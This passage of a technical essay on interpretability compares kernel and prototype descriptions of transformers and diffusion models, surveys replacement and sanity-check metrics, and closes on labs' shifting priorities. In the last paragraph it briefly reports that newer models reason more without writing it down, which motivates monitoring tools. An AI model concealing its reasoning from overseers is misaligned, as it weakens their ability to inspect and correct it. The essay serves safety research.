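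The evidence that the blocks work this way is weaker than the evidence about outputs. Pather estimated a direction in the residual stream for each character and checked whether a block's MLP output pointed towards the characters that its similar strings predicted. By a fairly loose criterion, the output did so for 82% of prompts in the last block and 50% in the first, compared with about 21% and 16% by chance.

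The kernel here is the similarity between two MLP outputs, so we have to run the transformer on the prompt and on every training string to evaluate it. Even with a perfect match, the method would therefore describe only what the model does with a class of similar strings. It would not explain the hardest part, which is how the transformer produces similar outputs for those strings.

### The ideal image denoiser

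In image generation, researchers can derive the kernel from the training task. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To generate a new picture, a program starts with pure noise and repeatedly applies the model to remove a little of it.

Leaving out a rescaling, a noisy training image is $z = x + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original and $\varepsilon$ is random Gaussian noise. Training minimises the squared error of the model's guess, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible originals, weighted by their probability given $z$. If the only possible originals are the training images $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, all equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

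$$D(z) = \frac{\sum_i \exp(-\|z - x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)\, x_i}{\sum_j \exp(-\|z - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

The ideal denoiser is exactly a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Its stored points are the training images, its kernel is a Gaussian, and its bandwidth is the noise level. Its weights are a softmax of the negative squared distances.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why a model that learned this function perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Suppose the training set has two one-pixel images, with values −1 and 1, and the noisy value is 0.2. At $\sigma = 1$, the image with value 1 gets 60% of the weight and the estimate is 0.20. At $\sigma = 0.3$, it gets 99% and the estimate is 0.98. As the noise level falls, the bandwidth narrows, and the picture moves towards whichever training image has the most weight. Moving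 closer raises that image's weight further, so the process ends at a copy of it.

With larger images, the ideal average settles on a copy much earlier. With 100 pixels that all have the value 0.2, the second image already has $e^{40}$ times the weight of the first at $\sigma = 1$. To avoid this, the number of training images would have to grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Real diffusion models sometimes copy training images but mostly produce new ones, so they cannot be computing the ideal average.

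### Averages over patches

Kamb and Ganguli asked what the best denoiser would be for a network that cannot compare whole images. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends on a limited neighbourhood of the input, and the network applies the same operation at every location. Under these two constraints, the best estimate is still a kernel average, but each pixel has its own:

$$D(z)_p = \frac{\sum_q \exp(-\|z_{\Omega_p} - q\|^2/2\sigma^2)\, q_0}{\sum_{q'} \exp(-\|z_{\Omega_p} - q'\|^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

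Here $z_{\Omega_p}$ is the square patch around pixel $p$, the sum covers every patch $q$ of that size in the training images, and $q_0$ is the patch's central pixel. Different parts of the picture can now converge to patches from different images, which produces a mosaic.

In the simplest case, there are two training images, one all black and one all white, and the patches are three by three pixels. The ideal denoiser can generate only those two images, while the patch version can generate any black-and-white image in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such images grows exponentially with the size of the image.

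Kamb and Ganguli ran this formula and two kinds of trained network from the same starting noise and compared the results. The table shows the median $r^2$, the share of variation in a generated picture that the formula accounts for.

| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
|--|--|--|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
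| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.94 or 0.95 for the best network on clothing and small photographs. The formula also reproduced specific mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether a leg forms in one part of the picture doesn't depend on what forms in distant parts.

The theory uses some information from the networks it describes. The patch size shrinks during generation, and Kamb and Ganguli calibrated it against the trained networks at each noise level. They also restricted patches near an image's edge to matching training patches in a similar position, because edges reveal a pixel's location. For the U-Net trained on faces, the best version used only patches from the same location in each training image. Still, they made only a few choices for a whole dataset, while Nguyen chose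 a rule anew for every token.

Attention weakens the agreement. Kamb and Ganguli applied the same formula to a pretrained U-Net with self-attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect each other directly. On 100 pictures, the formula's median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to turn the formula's mosaic into a recognisable object, often by separating the object from a smoother background. The patch theory does not explain how attention does this.

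### Attention as aggregator, MLP as predictor

*How Do DiTs Denoise?* (Kang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) splits denoising in diffusion transformers, which treat each patch of an image as a token, into two jobs. An aggregator selects and summarises the parts of the noisy image that help with a given patch, and a predictor reconstructs the clean patch from that summary. In Kamb and Ganguli's theory, the aggregator is a fixed square of pixels and the predictor is a softmax average over training patches. Kang and colleagues propose that in a diffusion transformer, attention is the aggregator, with weights that depend on the image, and the MLP is the predictor, with learned keys and values.

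They tested the first half by using one model's attention weights to choose which patches a second model could use. At low noise, with 32 of 256 patches kept, this choice gave a smaller error than any fixed rule, including taking the nearest patches. At high noise, taking the nearest patches did about as well or better. Attention therefore seems to find useful context that a fixed neighbourhood misses, mainly at low noise, when the picture has taken shape.

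For the second half, they trained small models on faces with four different predictors. The first three use one memory for all layers.

| Predictor | What it stores | Weights |
|--|--|--|
| Learned prototypes | 32 prototype images, with a separate entry for each position | Softmax |
| Shared cross-attention | Keys and values for all positions | Softmax, times a learned factor |
| Shared MLP | Keys and values for all positions | GELU, can be negative |
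| Ordinary MLP | Separate keys and values in each layer | GELU, can be negative |

The learned prototypes are closest to the kernel theory, with learned images in place of training images. They produced worse pictures than the best designs that share memory across all positions, as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). With eight heads each, the shared MLP beat shared cross-attention at all three model sizes and in both training runs. In larger models, the shared MLP also beat the ordinary MLP on three datasets, with an FID of 11.1 versus 14.5 on faces, though each model was trained only once.

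This agrees with the TokenFormer experiments, in which weights that don't have to form an average also worked better than a softmax. However, the designs differ in several ways, and some of the prototype models needed a lower learning rate partway through training to recover from instability. True averages over prototypes were not the best predictor among these designs, but we can't infer from this what the keys and values of an ordinary MLP represent.

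Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned face generators on related pictures, such as animal faces, and copied only some of the changed matrices back into the original model. Copying the query and key matrices left the pictures looking more like the original faces, while copying the value, output and MLP matrices made them look more like the new ones. This fits the idea that queries and keys select context while the other matrices determine appearance. But they acknowledge that their framework's link to models with many layers is indirect. They also give no formula for predicting individual pictures, so their work has no counterpart to the $r^2$ of 0.77.

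### Why some models are easier to predict

An $r^2$ of 0.90 for pictures is not directly comparable with a 57% match for words, because a generated picture can score well with a few details wrong, while a predicted token has to match exactly. Still, the differences in agreement between the descriptions are large enough to need an explanation, and part of the explanation is probably how much of the input matters.

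Each part of an image depends mostly on nearby parts. In one diffusion transformer that Kang and colleagues tested, using only 32 of 256 patches raised the denoising error by about 7% at a moderate noise level and by 22% at a noise level four times as high. In text, a name or a "not" many words back can change the next word, and which earlier words matter differs from sentence to sentence. One kernel with an adjustable width can describe a convolutional network because its neighbourhood is fixed, but a transformer selects its context separately for each input. Both the drop to 0.77 for the image model with attention and the gap between Nguyen's fixed and hindsight rules appear where a description leaves out that selection.

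Agreement also seems to be highest where a kernel average is close to the best solution of the training task. Kamb and Ganguli proved that, for the convolutional denoisers, a kernel average is the best solution under the network's constraints. For smooth functions in a prompt, kernel regression has nearly the smallest error that any method can guarantee, and the models Shen and colleagues trained developed scores resembling a Gaussian kernel. For linear functions, fitting a line is better than averaging, and earlier studies found that transformers with linear attention do something closer to fitting a line.

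The language-modelling counterpart of the ideal denoiser predicts whatever followed the exact same text in the training data. Like the ideal denoiser, it only memorises, and it cannot make a prediction for a text that never occurred there. A useful language model has to treat some different texts as similar, and the training task does not specify which ones, so the network has to learn this. In a convolutional denoiser, the architecture and the Gaussian noise determine which inputs count as similar before training begins.

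## What would a full explanation need to add?

A full explanation would state what a trained network treats as similar and predict the network's behaviour from that. The kernel and prototype formulas do neither on their own, because they leave the learned parts as matrices of numbers. An explanation would have to describe those parts in terms other than the weights, and the description would have to be shorter than the model. It would also have to work when substituted for the real components, perform better on the trained network than on an untrained one, and predict the effects of interventions. Researchers can test each of these requirements, but no published description of a large language model meets all of them.

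### Describing the kernel without the weights

For an attention head, the description should be a rule that predicts its attention weights on new text without using its matrices.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, look for such rules in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of each layer, which approximates every vector as a sum of feature directions $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$. An attention score is linear in both of the vectors it compares, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

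$$x_t^\top W x_s \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i(t)\, a_j(s)\; f_i^\top W f_j$$

The exact version adds terms for biases and for the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Each pair of features multiplies the kernel by its own factor, so a pair that adds 3 to the score makes the kernel about 20 times as large.

In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". The heads attend to "Sue" because of two matches between query and key. A feature for "Mary" in the query matches a feature for "the token after Mary" in the key, and features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. A reader can understand this kernel without seeing the weights, although Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification.

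Other heads attend to things that don't belong together. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city wrongly included. In one head, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city 98% of the time. The vectors of a country and its own cities have an average cosine of 0.17 in the residual stream, but the head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47. This kernel is therefore small for closely related places.

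A plausible rule can also fail on inputs that nobody has checked. One early head in Haiku has three unrelated uses: it links the two tokens of a year, links the pieces of a long word, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. The matching features suggest that the head links the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Another head helps select answers to multiple-choice questions, but they have no description of it precise enough to test.

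A method that worked for every head would be more useful than case studies. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained pairs of features to reproduce attention patterns, letting each query feature interact with only one key feature. They struggled to match the patterns closely with a reasonable number of active features, and about 1,000 features for induction accounted for nearly all of the attention they reproduced. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space of queries and keys into a few low-dimensional parts that people can interpret. Explaining a token's score does not fully explain its attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which of those other tokens matter.

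### Replacing the real components

In a replacement test of an MLP layer, the substitute is usually a transcoder. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* defines a transcoder with essentially the same formula as an ungated MLP layer. Transcoders typically have many more units than the layer they imitate, but only a few of those units are active on any one token. So we can regard a transcoder as a larger set of candidate prototypes, which researchers hope are easier to interpret than the original neurons.

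A common score for such substitutes is recovered loss. It compares the rise in the model's loss after the replacement with the rise when zeros replace the same activations:

$$\text{recovered loss} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{substitute}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 nats for the original model, 2.3 with the substitute and 8.0 with zeros. The substitute recovers 95% of the loss, even though the model's perplexity is 35% higher than before. Zeros can raise the loss so much that even a mediocre substitute gets a high score.

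Errors also grow when researchers replace many layers at once, because each substitute passes its errors on to the next. If each of 32 substitutes independently preserved the model's top prediction 98% of the time, all 32 together would preserve it only 52% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but small errors in each layer can still add up to a large one.

Cross-layer transcoders reduce this problem by letting a unit that reads from one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers as well. Even so, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a model with all its MLP outputs replaced in this way makes the same top prediction as the original on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text. This is disappointing because the test kept the model's real attention layers. For comparison, Nguyen's fixed phrase-matching rule agreed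 with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 44% of Wikipedia tokens without running any part of the model.

Researchers who study one prompt at a time can avoid these errors by adding back whatever the transcoder missed and fixing the attention patterns at their original values. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. However, the corrections, called error nodes in circuit diagrams, have no interpretation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures their importance with two scores. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the prediction more. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the prediction that passes through no error nodes.

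The replacement score does not measure how well a model works after the replacement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) groups it with measures of reconstruction, and judges replacement by how closely the new model's predictions match the original's. Using more units can also raise a transcoder's replacement score. In the *Cross-Layer TopK* comparison, the design with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to the design's 452 active units per token, compared with 360 for the paper's own design.

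Attention layers are harder to replace. Kamath and colleagues tried two methods of reconstructing attention outputs, but errors accumulated in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the diagrams. They now apply a new autoencoder to the real residual stream at every layer. This stops the errors from accumulating, but the autoencoders no longer form a working replacement for the model.

Keeping the strongest of the original neurons may work better than training substitutes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts layers and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2 nats, perplexity rose by about 6%. The remaining 8% of activations would still need an explanation.

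### Beating an untrained network

Some measures of interpretability give high scores to networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As in the study by Ye and colleagues, a language model described each feature and tested the description on other text. In the larger models, the features of trained and random networks got similar scores. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

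A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, which may be why its features are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range. Scoring only how well features can be described does not capture this difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. Their partly random autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones.

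| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|--|--|--|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these baselines is only partly random, because it keeps every feature direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which still allows a learned component of up to 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 can carry a lot of information. The results therefore don't show that learned directions are useless, but they do show that the usual scores cannot confirm that an autoencoder has found the right ones. In a test on artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation but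 recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

Descriptions of kernels and prototypes need the same check, because random heads also have kernels and random neurons also have prototypes. Recovered loss needs a different baseline because, as Heap and colleagues point out, a random network predicts so badly that its loss would stay very high even with a perfect substitute for a component. A fairer comparison would be with a simple substitute in the trained model, such as a kernel that depends only on position.

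### Predicting the effect of a change

If a head's kernel matches a feature, changing that feature should predictably change the output. Kamath and colleagues tested this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". They weakened the features for names of aunts and uncles at the token "Sally", but only where selected heads compare queries with keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In another experiment, the model had to confirm that a banana is yellow. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in a few heads' queries changed its answer from "Yes" to "No".

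Luger and colleagues changed the text itself. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head that singles out the wrong city also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an ordinary "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had added features for Zambia to that "a", so the head was again linking two places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, as the rule predicts. When the other 51 African countries were used as replacements, the median weight was 0.27. The rule predicted the direction of the change much better than its size.

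Other heads can also compensate for a change. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. So even a correct description of one head may not predict what happens when that head is removed.

A successful edit also doesn't prove that a description is good, since the partly random autoencoders did as well at editing as the trained ones. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a kernel, that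 would mean predicting the size of an effect on new text and comparing the prediction with a rival rule's.

### Being shorter than the model

A description as long as the model would not help a reader much. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 gated neurons each, and every neuron has two input vectors and one output vector, each containing 4,096 numbers.

| Stored in the MLP layers of Llama 3 8B | Amount |
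|--|--|
| Neurons | 458,752 |
| Keys (input vectors) | 917,504 |
| Values (output vectors) | 458,752 |
| Numbers in all these vectors | 5.6 billion |

These vectors make up about 70% of the model's parameters, so listing them as prototypes would hardly shorten the description of the model. The 1,024 attention heads also compute new keys and values for every text.

Sparse autoencoders make the list longer. Korznikov and colleagues trained one on a single layer of this model, and it has 131,072 features. Autoencoders of that size for all 32 layers would have 4.2 million features and 34 billion parameters, more than four times as many parameters as the model has.

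Written descriptions would be much shorter. At ten words per neuron, the list would run to 4.6 million words. But nobody can calculate a neuron's exact response from a phrase such as "words related to Texas", so the list would probably fail a replacement test. A single behaviour is easier to explain briefly. For example, roughly 200 neurons determine whether the model uses "is" or "are", but each new behaviour needs its own list of neurons.

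Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, the larger dictionaries may be unnecessary. But a model like Llama 3 8B would still have hundreds of thousands of neurons to describe, so a short explanation would need rules that each cover many neurons. The rule for an induction head shows that this is sometimes possible, because one sentence covers every token in the vocabulary.

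### Are concepts points or directions?

The length of a description also depends on whether a concept corresponds to a point or a direction. A prototype is a point, while most sparse autoencoders look for directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that a method based on directions adds them up with strengths that can grow without limit, while a method based on points takes a weighted average, which always lies between the points. An MLP layer differs from a kernel-weighted average in much the same way.

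Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the design of an autoencoder limits which concepts it can find.

| Design | Where a feature is active | What the design assumes |
|--|--|--|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | In regions defined mainly by angle | Concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of features |
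| SpaDE | Near a stored point | Concepts are separated by distance |

Suppose three concepts lie on a line at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. No flat boundary can separate the middle one from both of the others, but a prototype at 2 can. SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues designed for such cases, gives the prototypes $p_i$ the weights

$$z = \text{sparsemax}\!\left(-\lambda \|x - p_1\|^2, \ldots, -\lambda \|x - p_m\|^2\right)$$

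As in sparse attention, these are the weights of an Epanechnikov kernel whose bandwidth adapts to the input. Apart from any constant term, SpaDE therefore reconstructs an activation as a kernel-weighted average.

SpaDE worked well where its assumption held. The experiments used the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well a single feature identified a concept. On artificial clusters that no flat boundary could separate, SpaDE scored 1, while the ReLU and JumpReLU designs scored at most 0.5. SpaDE also found a feature that scored 1 for each part of speech in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for a few of ten classes of photographs in DINOv2.

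These experiments used concepts that exclude one another, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. A word has only one part of speech in a given sentence, for example. Other properties can occur together, as when a text is French, formal and about cooking. Describing 20 independent yes-or-no properties takes 20 directions, whereas having a prototype near every combination would take 1,048,576 points. Prototypes therefore seem better suited to categories, while directions seem better suited to properties that combine freely.

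The two descriptions largely coincide for a single MLP neuron because its normalised inputs lie on a sphere. The important question is therefore whether the neurons' responses add up or compete. Results from an autoencoder that can only find directions do not answer this question.

### Building prototypes into the model

Another option is to train a model that has to use prototypes. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attention layers of a Llama-style model with layers called prototype mixers. Each mixer has 32 learned vectors, the prototypes $P_k$, and each prototype has a channel that carries information forward through the text.

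A token at position $j$, with normalised vector $n_j$, first divides its contribution among the channels according to its match with each prototype:

$$g_{jk} = \text{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{n_j \cdot P_k}{\tau_w}\right)$$

Here $\tau_w$ is a learned constant. Each channel then averages the values of all earlier tokens, with a decay rate $\beta_k$ that reduces the weight of distant ones:

$$m_{ik} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, g_{jk}\, V n_j}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, g_{jk}}$$

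Finally, the current token compares itself with the same prototypes, using a second softmax, and takes a weighted average of the 32 channels. (The first two layers also mix the values of neighbouring tokens.)

Each channel is a kernel-weighted average. A token's kernel value is its match with a prototype multiplied by a factor that decays with distance. For example, if $\beta_k = 0.5$, a token three steps back with a match of 0.8 and a token one step back with a match of 0.2 both have a kernel value of 0.1, so they get equal weight.

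Yordanov and colleagues trained a 12-layer version and three other models of the same depth on a dataset of about 250 million tokens. Mamba and DeltaNet are alternatives to softmax attention that need less computation for long texts. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests. The last column shows results from an AI judge that compared pairs of generated texts.

| Model | Perplexity | GLUE | Rating of generated text |
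|--|--|--|--|
| Llama-style transformer | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1042 |
| Prototype Transformer | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1021 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |

The Prototype Transformer's perplexity is 14% higher than the ordinary transformer's, although the judge preferred its writing. It is also weak on long texts. In a smaller version, perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0 when the context grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, while the other models improved slightly. Yordanov and colleagues think too much information has to pass through the channels.

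The prototypes can be edited with little effect on the rest of the model. Disrupting one that responded to female terms lowered the probability of "women" by 3.1% on average and by up to 16.6%, while changing perplexity by less than 0.3%. Disrupting a prototype for male terms raised the probability of "women" in some sentences, and disrupting a control prototype had almost no effect. In the test on "New Zealand", the probability fell by 10% on average and perplexity rose by up to 3.5%. These results are good evidence that some prototypes affect the model's predictions in ways that match their labels.

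The evidence that prototypes are easy to interpret is weaker. GPT-5.1 rated, from 1 to 10, how clearly one theme stood out in the ten sequences that most activated each prototype. Prototypes averaged 6.5, compared with 5.5 to 5.9 for sparse autoencoder features from the ordinary transformer, 5.0 for its attention heads and 3.2 for a null model. But GPT-5.1 also counted an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype. Yordanov and colleagues warn that some prototypes have several meanings and that the labels are only approximations.

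The design guarantees the form of the mixers but not what their prototypes mean. It also keeps ordinary SwiGLU layers as its MLP layers, and these are as hard to interpret as those of any other transformer. A model fully interpretable by design would have to replace those layers too.

### Is a complete account still the goal?

Two of the largest interpretability teams no longer make a complete account of a model's mechanisms their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long tried to break models down into interpretable parts and explain how those parts interact, but a complete account has proved difficult, and the team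 now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

Lindsey gives another reason for the change besides difficulty. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools for inspecting their internal activity more urgent. Such a tool can be useful without describing every kernel and prototype, as long as it detects the behaviour that matters.
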